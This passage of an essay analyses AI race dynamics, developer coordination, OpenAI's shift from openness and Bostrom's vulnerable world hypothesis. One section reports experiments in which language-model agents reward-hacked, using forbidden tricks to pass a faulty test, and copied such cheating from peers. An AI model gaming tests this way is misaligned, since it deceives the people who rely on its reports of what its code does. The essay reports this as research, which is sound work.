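Most later models keep the assumption that safety slows development. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race over many rounds in which developers who follow safety procedures spend more and move more slowly. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks this disadvantage can be partly reversed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he described telling recruits who had joined because of a responsible practice to let the companies they turned down know that this was the reason. He reported that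 those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. If he is right, precautions that attract talented people also make a team more capable, which partly offsets the disadvantage. But this works best for precautions that outsiders can see, and probably doesn't work for extra months of testing. Amodei also called the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and asked for legislation to restrain it.

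### Whether the teams could agree to slow down

The teams in the 2013 model would gain a great deal from an agreement to take every precaution. With two teams, full enmity and capabilities between 0 and 1, each team wins half the time and the winner's AGI works only a third of the time, so each team's expected payoff is 1/6. If both could bind themselves to such an agreement, each team's expected payoff would be 1/2. Armstrong and colleagues mentioned agreements of this kind as a remedy but did not model them.

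*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the 2013 model with an agreement to share the winnings. Sharing makes losing less painful, which has much the same effect as lowering enmity. *The IAEA Solution* examines a bargain in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard gives up one kind of technology in return. Under some conditions, neither side has a reason to break the bargain, so it needs no outside enforcement. Sharing technology thus reduces the risk when the recipient agrees to restraint in return, which free publication does not require.

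Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines whether two firms might slow down without a contract. At each moment, each firm chooses a speed between zero and some maximum, and can see and respond to what the other does. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at its own steady rate, g, which is a fraction of the firms' maximum speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only when the more advanced firm is ahead of that knowledge. A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a lower rate β with its rival's.

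The outcome depends on how the danger compares with two thresholds:

- If the rate of disaster is below (1 − g)(α − β), the extra growth that both firms get by racing together, they race. Even as a pair they would rather take the risk.
- If it is between that and (1 − g)α, either outcome can last. Both firms would prefer to keep pace with safety, but neither gains by slowing down while the other races.
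- If it is above (1 − g)α, the extra growth a firm gets by racing whatever its rival does, permanent racing can't last. A firm does better by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing.

The experiment on falling behind used a simpler game with the same pattern. If two players must each choose always to be safe or always to cut corners, the only equilibrium is for both to cut corners when doing so has less than about a 51% chance of ruining the player who does it. When that chance is above about 92%, the only equilibrium is for both to be safe. Between those two values, both outcomes are equilibria.

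In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research helps, in contrast to the warning from Stafford and colleagues. If g rises from half the maximum speed to nine-tenths of it, both thresholds fall by four-fifths. Their result on information is also the opposite of the 2013 model's. When a firm can temporarily hide its latest models, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so restraint is harder to sustain. Teams in the 2013 model choose only once, so they can use information about a rival only to decide how far to cut their own precautions, whereas firms that interact repeatedly can use it to check that the other is holding back. Real developers release models every few months and watch each other closely, which favours the newer result. That result would no longer apply if a developer could win outright with a model it had kept secret.

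Two features of Fudenberg and Koh's model make it less reassuring. Its firms care only about their own lost profits, so they might keep racing despite a risk that is far too large for everyone else. It also has only two firms, just as the models of Emery-Xu and Stafford have only two states. These later models help explain how rivals behave but are much less informative about how many there should be, so the case that more developers mean more danger still rests largely on the simple argument of 2013.

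### The race in 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies described the same predicament in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They added that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The letter has 1,386 signatories, including Amodei, the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

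As Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the signatories asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing down if it ever became necessary. They did not ask anybody to slow down yet. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed to help establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed. This could matter in Fudenberg and Koh's middle case, where two firms would both rather slow down but each needs some reason to expect the other to do so.

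The letter is good evidence that people inside the race feel the pressure the model describes. It is weaker evidence that they can't resist it, since a developer that blames competition also excuses its own speed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off cooperating. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this picture for rival countries. It argues that racing also brings risks to the racer, that its rewards are probably smaller than people think, and that it makes the opponent more likely to race, so a selfish country would often do better to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh cite other critics, who suspect that government intervention would mainly protect the companies already in front. In that case,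 a slowdown could reduce the danger from racing but concentrate development further.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for slower growth in capabilities so that safety work could keep up. On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. His main reasons, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), were to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. No incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

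One reader of that post wondered whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the next stage. Another explained why a developer might slow down but refuse to stop. If it believes things have an 80% chance of going well if it wins and a 60% chance if somebody else does, it will think that dropping out makes the world less safe. Goertzel reasons similarly.

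If the delay was real, it does not contradict the 2013 model, in which a leader uses its lead to work on safety. Anthropic's models topped Artificial Analysis's ranking in October, and six weeks is shorter than the few months Amodei mentioned. A better test would be whether a company delays by longer than its lead, or whether its rivals slow down in response. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, asked whether anyone else would follow.

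The delay probably did little to postpone dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay will push them back by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. But in the 2013 model, the date of AGI doesn't matter in itself, only the safety of the winner's system. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model harder to steal and better aligned, the delay could be more valuable than those few days suggest, though nobody has estimated that benefit.

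Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop the next. The AI Futures Project expects this to have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept it up while AI took over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and had hoped for "an extra year or two". *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are this short because researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse.

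How long a lead is enough depends on how much time full safety requires, which the 2013 model takes as given. A lead of 1 in the model equals the time a team would lose by taking every precaution. If those precautions took six months, a three-month lead would count as 0.5, and a leader facing an enmity of 0.5 could be completely safe. If they took five years, the same lead would count as 0.05, and the leader's safety at the same enmity would be 0.1.

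The model also assumes that enmity is the same among all teams, but in practice it differs between rivals. Suppose full safety takes a year, and the leader is three months ahead of a domestic rival whose enmity is 0.25 and nine months ahead of a foreign one whose enmity is 1. The domestic rival would let the leader take every precaution, while the foreign rival would limit the leader's safety to 0.75 despite being much further behind. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety and maintain its export controls. The controls should lengthen the American lead, but they may also increase China's enmity, and in the model a longer lead adds no safety if enmity grows in proportion.

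Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risk very small, and he rejects stopping or pausing development, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland and his colleagues think that making the risk that small would take many years of slowdown. By Amodei's figures, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Lifland is right, no American developer has a long enough lead to slow down that much on its own, and even all of them together would need an agreement with China.

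## OpenAI's founding promise, 2015

In May 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that people almost certainly could not stop the development of AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In June he proposed a laboratory that would build the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". Both messages appear in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which draws on a later lawsuit between the two men.

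Altman, Musk and their colleagues announced OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory in December 2015. They wrote on its website that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted those words the next day.

### Many AIs against a bad one

Musk and Altman explained their reasoning in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, which Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* quotes at length. Musk said that some people want many AIs and others want a small number, and that "probably many is good". Altman wanted AI to be free to everyone, so that no single entity would be a million times more powerful than any human. He expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence eventually, but said it would be open source so that everybody could use it, not just Google. The founders therefore meant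 to share both their research and the finished system, and they feared a concentration of power more than any other catastrophe.

Levy asked whether sharing AI widely would also empower "Dr. Evil". Musk said the founders had debated that quite a bit. Altman answered that most humans are good and together can contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He thought it would be far worse if Dr. Evil got hold of a single dominant AI, or if that AI went "off the rails", and there was nothing to counteract it. Musk said the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, because then no small group could have "AI superpower".

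OpenAI's founders claimed that nobody can dominate a world in which everybody has AI, and that many AIs will restrain a dangerous one. The first claim could be true even if the second is false, since equally powerful people can still destroy one another. Altman's comparison with human society works because a violent person can usually harm only a few others before somebody steps in. It would not work for an attack that kills millions before anyone notices.

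### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, replied on December 17. He imagined people in the 1920s who fear that one country will monopolize the atomic bomb by controlling the world's uranium. To prevent this, they invent a bomb that anyone can make from Model T Ford parts, and they mail the instructions to every household. A mistake in building the bomb will blow up a hemisphere. No country can monopolize the bomb any more, but both hemispheres are destroyed within a week.

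Alexander thought Levy and the founders were wrong to ask who would use a superintelligence, because it was doubtful that anyone could control one. Even Dr. Evil controlling one would be a better outcome than he expected. He instead imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. In his view, Dr. Amoral would win any fair race. Dr. Good could hope to attract the best researchers and build a lead, but publishing the work would give that lead away.

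The Singularity Institute's case for secrecy and the race model of 2013 rest on much the same idea. Alexander was clearer about when it applies. He agreed that OpenAI's approach makes sense if AI improves slowly and is easy to control, because many developers will then have similar systems and time to correct them. But if AI improves very fast and is hard to control, there is little time between the first useful AI and AIs that nobody really "has", so it does not help that everyone owns one.

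He gave two reasons to expect fast improvement. First, evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to people with nuclear weapons. Second, he suspected that human intelligence came largely from bigger brains. If so, once researchers had found the basic principles, they might reach human level by giving the program enough neurons, and superintelligence by giving it ten times as many. Later developers did improve AI by making it bigger, but each tenfold increase has required far more chips and electricity, which turned out to matter a great deal for his argument.

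Alexander also considered the danger that AI would concentrate power, and found it too small to justify the risk of publishing AI research. People had feared that Microsoft would exploit its monopoly, and then Apple and Google outcompeted it. He argued that a government would break up a company it saw becoming a rival. A company could overpower the government only if its AI improved too quickly for anyone to respond, and publishing AI research is most dangerous in that case.

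This last point is his best, because it shows that it is inconsistent to fear a sudden seizure of power but assume slow progress when recommending openness. It does not address power that grows gradually and legally, or a government that is itself the problem. Alexander relied on the state to restrain companies without asking who would restrain a state that had AGI and no longer needed its citizens' cooperation. He also argued that even a world under Google's rule would be much better than extinction. That is true, but the choice also depends on how likely each outcome is, which he did not estimate.

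Alexander was puzzled that people who had read Bostrom would found such a project. He wondered if it was "an act of desperation" by a careful team that could not keep up with its rivals without help from academics and open-source programmers.

### Openness and the leader's options

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) was, as far as he knew, the first academic treatment of the dispute. By openness he mainly meant promptly publishing source code, algorithms and scientific insights. He separated the control problem, how to make an AI do what its designers intend, from the political problem, how to get those who control it to serve the common good. OpenAI's founders had talked to Levy mostly about the political problem, and Alexander had responded by raising the control problem.

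Bostrom thought openness affects the control problem mainly by bringing competitors closer together. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so more of them will be close to the front and the leader will lose two options.

One use of a lead is to pause for safety work. Some of that work may depend on the details of the finished system, so nobody can do it in advance. If it takes six months, a developer with a one-year lead can do it and still be first, but one with a two-month lead would give up first place to a competitor that may skip it.

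The other is to use a safe design that performs worse. Bostrom gave the example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. In the 2013 model, precautions only delay the building of AGI, and the race ends when someone builds it. With a slower design, the leader is still at a disadvantage after building AGI. It needs a large enough lead to get by with the slow system until researchers find a better method or governments agree to stop anyone from launching the unsafe version.

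A larger field is also more likely to include a developer who will go ahead without safeguards. If each developer independently has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one will is 41% with five developers and 88% with twenty.

Openness may also speed up AI in general, which leaves less time to prepare. Safety researchers already publish most of their work, so more openness would help them less than it helps everyone else. But Bostrom expected this effect to be modest. He also saw one clear benefit of openness, which is that outside experts can correct developers' bias about safety. Developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because an incapable system soon disappoints them, while an unsafe one may seem fine for a long time. Outsiders may also care about safety more than the developer does, because it benefits everyone.

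### Small groups and singletons

On the political problem, Bostrom agreed with Musk that openness usually makes a small group less likely to take control of the future, but he described one exception. If nearly all the discoveries are public and computers are already powerful enough, whoever adds the last insight may win, and that could be someone working in a garage. Closed development favours large teams by more than their size alone would suggest, because each team must make every discovery itself.

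Suppose one laboratory has 1,000 researchers and a hundred small teams have ten each. If the chance of winning grows with the square of a team's size, as it might in closed development, one of the small teams wins about 1% of the time. If it grows in proportion to size, as it might in open development when only one insight is missing, one of them wins half the time. Openness would then make it far more likely that a team of ten makes decisions that affect everybody.

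If computing power is what developers lack, openness instead favours those who can buy more. Bostrom thought this would keep influence over AI roughly in line with existing wealth and political power, because computing power was fairly widely distributed and one company was unlikely to get most of it. His assumption about its distribution looks less safe now that five companies own most of the world's AI computing power.

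Openness also makes a singleton less likely. This is separate from its effect on control by a small group, since a democratic world federation would also be a singleton. Bostrom gave two reasons to want the coordination a singleton could provide. First, in a multipolar world, one with many independent powers, somebody will eventually release an organism that is cheap to engineer and very expensive to defend against, whether by accident, for blackmail or in war. Second, if AI systems turn out to be capable of welfare, nobody in such a world could stop their owners from copying them until each copy earned only enough to pay for its own hardware and electricity. A country that outlawed this would lose the work to other countries.

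Bostrom tentatively concluded that the political effects of openness were, on balance, bad for humanity's survival. Musk would presumably have counted the lower chance of a singleton as a benefit. A singleton can prevent a disaster that no independent state could, but if it becomes a tyranny, no outside power can oppose it. Openness makes both protective and tyrannical singletons less likely, so Bostrom's conclusion holds only if a protective one is likely enough, which he did not estimate.

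### Why many AIs might not check one another

Bostrom then raised several objections to the founders' second claim, that many AIs will restrain a dangerous one.

AIs that keep each other in check would not necessarily benefit people. He observed that many modern humans once competed with one another, and this did little to help the other hominid species alive at the time.

The AIs might also fail together. Open development makes it easier for laboratories to build on the same code, so their systems may share a flaw. If five systems each had a 5% chance of failing because of the same flaw, all five would fail together one time in twenty, compared with about once in three million if their failures were independent. Even systems without a shared flaw can cause a disaster through their interactions, as simple trading programs did in the 2010 stock market "flash crash". A balance between AIs that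 holds at first may also break down later.

Bostrom added that if having many AIs did help, a single developer might be better at arranging it, because it could ensure the AIs were equally capable. Its AIs would probably be more alike than those of separate developers, but openness makes theirs more alike too.

He also set out what would have to be true for the founders to be right:

- AIs with different goals check one another even if they share a design.
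- Separate developers give their AIs different goals. A single developer would not, because an AI that pursues somebody else's goal is partly wasted on its owner.
- No AI, and no coalition of AIs, is strong enough to seize control.
- A state is strong enough to regulate the AIs and enforce the law.

Under these conditions, AIs might compete for customers and investors much as companies do. Bostrom thought that without a strong state, people might be more like the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which had to attach themselves to a powerful neighbour and hope it won. The need for a strong state is awkward for advocates of decentralization because it means somebody must remain more powerful than the AIs, and the founders had hoped nobody would need to be.

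### An experiment with 20,000 agents

In 2015 nobody could test any of this. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examined a small version of the question in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent was a session in which a language model worked on a task by itself with a few tools. The task was a programming problem with several tests, including a faulty one that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognizes the test and returns the answer it expects. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the faulty test. An agent that used a forbidden trick to pass was "reward hacking", or cheating.

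In many of the experiments, agents could also read what other agents had submitted. These results are for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the model Vaid used most. They come from several experiments with slightly different instructions, so small differences between the results mean little.

| What the agent could see | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| A team record with only honest work | 4% |
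| A team record with a cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34% |
| In a network of 256 agents, code from neighbours that had not cheated | 2% |
| In a network of 256 agents, code from at least one neighbour that had | 44% |

In the networks, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. He did not mark anything as accepted. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later, even though the 64 honest agents made up a quarter of the network.

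The honest agents did better when they could warn the others. In the networks, their warnings held the cheating rate at 12%. In a smaller experiment with one cheater in view, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But warnings were much less effective once the record marked the cheat as accepted. In that case, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the record carried no mark.

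The AI reviewer's record is more encouraging for Altman, because here an AI whose job was to check other AIs' work reliably caught their cheating. It ran on the same model as the agents it judged, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. If such a reviewer decides which code anyone uses, it keeps out nearly all the cheating, even though a third of the agents that saw the rejected work went on to cheat themselves.

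The experiments come closest to the case that worried Bostrom most, in which the AIs are copies of one design. Four-fifths of the sessions and every agent in the networks used gpt-5.6-luna. Other models behaved differently. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A network of different models might therefore resist cheating better than a uniform one, but Vaid did not build a mixed network. He also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so it would be risky to rely on any one company's models to be the honest ones.

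The results have other limits. Every task was a programming problem that no honest agent could pass, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The cheating did not always last, and on a second problem all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rules. The agents were also teammates with no reason to oppose one another and no power to stop a cheater, while Altman imagined AIs that work for different people and defend them. The experiments did not test that version of his claim, but they do count against the simpler hope that a majority of well-behaved AIs will contain a few bad ones merely by being present.

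### How OpenAI closed

OpenAI's leaders privately gave up the promise of full openness about three weeks after making it. On January 2, 2016, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, sent Musk a link to Alexander's post and warned that open-sourcing AI might increase the risk to the world. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, summarized the post for Musk and accepted much of it. He wrote that it would make sense to be less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI. The "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, he wrote, but "it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup", copying in Altman, less than an hour after Hassabis's email. The emails are in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026).

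Sutskever added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the moment, "for recruitment purposes". Alexander's guess about desperation was therefore partly right, because openness helped a new laboratory attract researchers who wanted to publish. When OpenAI (2024) quoted the email to show that Musk had never expected it to open-source AGI, it ended the quotation just before the part about recruitment.

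Bostrom considered the same plan of starting open and closing later. He thought early openness would do little harm, because whatever a laboratory published years before AGI would have spread by then anyway. But he also saw that if a laboratory can close whenever it likes, its early openness doesn't assure anyone that it will share AGI. That assurance was one of the main reasons for being open.

OpenAI soon also had a financial reason to become less open. In early 2017, by OpenAI's account, its leaders realized that AGI would need vast amounts of computing power and billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a non-profit could raise. That July, according to emails OpenAI released later, Sutskever estimated that they could build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware; Anthropic now spends nearly that much in a quarter.

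The founders agreed to create a for-profit company but disagreed about who should run it. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. The others refused, saying that no individual should have absolute control over OpenAI. In September 2017, Sutskever reminded Musk of his own worry that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship". The founders had set out to prevent one person from controlling AGI, and now had to decide whether to allow one of their own to do so. Publishing OpenAI's code would not have settled this dispute, which was about how to divide control within a single developer.

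OpenAI's public statements changed in 2018. In its charter, it wrote that it still published most of its research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future, while sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. This is close to Bostrom's advice to be open about safety methods and goals and more careful with code. In 2016, Krakovna had similarly distinguished technical information from strategic information such as goals and forecasts, but warned that outsiders can hardly verify how much a company is sharing. OpenAI also dropped the wish to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way" from its mission statement in 2018, as the programmer Simon Willison found by comparing its tax filings.

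OpenAI first withheld a model for safety reasons in February 2019. It announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a version about a twelfth of that size, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already trained and released their own copy in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing. Critics took the episode as a false alarm. It showed that the delay gained by withholding a model depends on how much a copy costs, and in this case the delay was about six months. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it did not even disclose the model's size, citing both competition and safety.

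The two motives are hard to separate from outside. Sutskever's email is good evidence that the safety argument came before the need for billions, but commercial motives later shaped OpenAI's thinking about openness too. In an October 2022 email to the board, which Willison (2026) quotes from the court record, Altman said he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before the start-up Stability did. He wrote that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". A company can thus give away a model's weights to limit the number of its competitors.

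Musk sued over OpenAI's change of course, and a jury rejected his $150 billion claim in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026). The company still uses the language of 2015. Euronews (2026) compared OpenAI's latest principles with those of 2018 and found less emphasis on AGI but the same promise to benefit all of humanity. Elsewhere OpenAI writes that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed". It mainly distributes the use of its models, through a service it controls. That may spread the benefits widely, but Altman told Levy in 2015 that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone.

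### Alexander's second thoughts

Alexander returned to the subject in August 2026, after OpenAI and more than a hundred other companies signed a letter supporting open-weight models. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he said he was neutral. He doubted that powerful open-weight models could last, but did not think it worth campaigning to ban them now.

On loss of control, he pointed out that nobody yet knows how to align AI, so it is already unsafe in the hands of large companies, before amateurs get it. If the companies do learn how, he argued, their closed models will be about six months ahead of the best open ones, as long as the pause in Bostrom's example, and they can use that time to warn people and prepare. But Epoch AI puts the lead nearer four months, and a company with closed rivals a few weeks behind it can't spend even those four months on safety without losing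 first place.

Misuse troubled him more. He expected criminals to use open models for hacking, and governments to ban them long before the damage became catastrophic. He made a similar argument about biological terrorism. Most such attacks by non-state groups have killed nobody, and AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack should come first and serve as a warning. He conceded that AI might advance from one level to the other without any attack in between. He did not address the problem that a ban after the first attack would come too late for models people had already downloaded.

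He had also become more sympathetic to the founders' fear. In 2015 he had joked about how horrible it would be if rich people had nicer things. Now he wrote that open weights could determine whether people enter the age of AGI as "free yeomen" or as "corporate serfs", and that defenders of open weights deserved a chance to show they could make openness work.

At the end of the post he explained that the original objection had been wrong because he and the other critics had not known about computing power, training or scaling. They had assumed that AGI would be an algorithm that could leak, and that anyone with a copy could then have matched a frontier laboratory. In fact, people can use an open-weight model, and companies do train Kimi K3 further for their own purposes, but they can't build its successor without many more chips. Dr. Amoral can therefore no longer win the race by downloading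 Dr. Good's plans and running them on a home computer.

Part of the old objection still holds after this correction. In 2016 Sutskever had already described the danger as someone unscrupulous with an "overwhelming amount of hardware". Several companies and at least two states now have that much, and a published method is still a shortcut for them, as Bostrom warned. The need for computing power also undermines what Musk and Altman told Levy. If AGI had required only an algorithm, publishing it might have made everyone roughly as powerful as Google. Someone who downloads a model today gets a capable assistant and perhaps some independence, but no way to keep a company like Google in check.

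## Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, 2019

In his paper on openness, Bostrom had warned that somebody in a multipolar world would eventually release a deadly engineered organism. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) develops this worry into a general argument about any technology that lets individuals do enormous damage. AI is only one of his examples, but AGI might be such a technology or help people invent one.

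### The urn and the glass bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or a mixed blessing. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck. Once people draw a ball, they can't put it back, just as a developer can't recall model weights that others have downloaded.

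In his main example, Bostrom supposes that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In the example, Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not persuade many colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, which would spread the secret. If the government closed every physics department, the students would try to guess the reason, and some would guess right. Scientists abroad would make the same discovery. In the optimistic scenario, after explosions in a few cities, governments might confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes, and execute people on the spot for owning forbidden materials. In the pessimistic scenario, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody is able to put a bomb together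 any more.

In Alexander's story of the Model T bomb, people cause the disaster by publishing the instructions, while in Bostrom's the discovery spreads even though people try to hide it. If Bostrom is right, closed development can delay a black ball but can't contain it forever.

### The hypothesis and its four types

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point have capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world has moved far enough away from what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines this condition by three features:

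- **Limited policing.** States can't reliably watch and stop individuals or small groups, even when more than 99% of the population strongly opposes what they are doing.
- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors, whom he calls "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves.

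Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, a drop in world output of more than half lasting over a decade, or something equally bad. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

He distinguishes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable:

| Type | His example | What goes wrong |
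|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual will cause it |
| 2a | Safe first strike | A few powerful actors can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do so |
| 2b | Worse global warming | Very many actors each gain by doing slight damage, which adds up |
| 0 | Surprising strangelets | A technology has a hidden flaw, and well-meaning people set off the disaster by accident |

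The number of parties that hold AGI matters most for Type 1, which covers misuse by individuals. In a note, Bostrom gives the race to superintelligence as an example of Type 2a. Two developers are enough for a race, so reducing a million holders to two would not remove the danger. A Type 0 disaster could happen with just one developer, for instance if its AGI had a flaw that nobody had thought to look for.

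In another note, Bostrom describes the catastrophe that advocates of decentralization fear most. Rulers with AI police and robot workers could kill much of their own population without risking a revolt or ruining the economy. He adds that the rulers would also have less reason to kill, since they could stay in power without it and could afford to give everyone a high standard of living. That may be true, but their subjects would depend entirely on the rulers' goodwill.

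### The many-actors calculation

Suppose N actors hold a dangerous technology, and each has the same yearly chance p of causing a catastrophe with it, whatever the others do. The chance that none of them does so in a given year is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is one in a million, the results are:

| Actors | Chance of catastrophe in one year | Time until the chance reaches 50% |
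|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 69,000 years |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 690 years |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 7 years |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 8 months |

Bostrom makes this argument mostly in words. He thinks some small fraction of people would choose any action, however reckless or immoral, and that more than one person in a million may belong to the apocalyptic residual. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, worked out the formula to help explain why astronomers see no alien civilizations. To estimate how many people might soon be able to engineer a deadly organism, he counted names on papers about genetic techniques and found nearly 180,000 that appeared on five or more papers in eight years. If only 10,000 people had the means to end civilization, and each had a one-in-ten-million chance of doing so each year, the cumulative risk would reach 1% in about ten years.

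The actors need not be malicious. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered people who all want what is best for everyone but decide separately whether to do something that affects the others. They showed that somebody will go ahead more often than is best, because it takes only one person who overrates the benefits. A developer that wrongly believes its AGI is safe fits this description. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on LessWrong, points out that Bostrom and his co-authors conceded that history does not clearly support a rule against acting alone.

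The alarming figures in the table rest on three assumptions, and each of them could fail.

Sotos's formula assumes that one attack by a single actor is enough to end technical civilization. Sotos describes an earlier model by Cooper, in which each of ten billion people has a yearly chance of one in ten million of releasing a disease that kills about half of humanity. In that model, the population takes 8,000 years on average to fall below 4,000. With the same numbers, Sotos's formula gives civilization an even chance of lasting about six hours. Cooper was measuring extinction rather than the end of technical civilization, but a gap that large still shows how much depends on the damage one attack can do. Bostrom similarly argues that if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that kills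 billions, he thinks civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years.

The calculation also assumes that the actors' chances are independent, but they may all depend on one unknown fact, such as whether the weapon can work. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it can't, and that each holder's yearly chance is two in a million if it can. The average is still one in a million, but the risk from a million holders falls from 63% to 43%. Imitation also makes attacks cluster, and Bostrom expects the first attack to give other people the idea.

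The actors are also easy to miscount. Bostrom cites evidence that for part of the Cold War the United States delegated the authority to launch nuclear weapons several levels down the chain of command. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. If ten companies have AGI and a thousand employees at each could misuse it, N is 10,000 rather than 10. At one in a million per actor, the yearly risk is then 1% instead of 0.001%.

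Finally, p must stay the same as N grows, so extra holders must do nothing for defence. If they do help, a million holders could in principle be as safe as ten, but defenders would have to stop all but one in 100,000 attacks. Sotos doubts that defenders against engineered diseases could do anything like this. They would have to detect the attack, identify the organism, and develop, manufacture and distribute a remedy, perhaps in billions of doses, before the disease took hold. Other technologies may be easier to defend against, and Vitalik Buterin's later proposal to favour defensive technology depends on that.

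### How many holders would be best

Bostrom did not weigh the danger of misuse against the danger that a sole holder of AGI would seize power permanently. Suppose the yearly chance of such a seizure is t when there is one holder, and t/N when there are N, because the others can resist. As long as both risks are small, the total is about Np + t/N. It is lowest when the two parts are equal, which happens when N = √(t/p). This table gives the best number of holders for various guesses:

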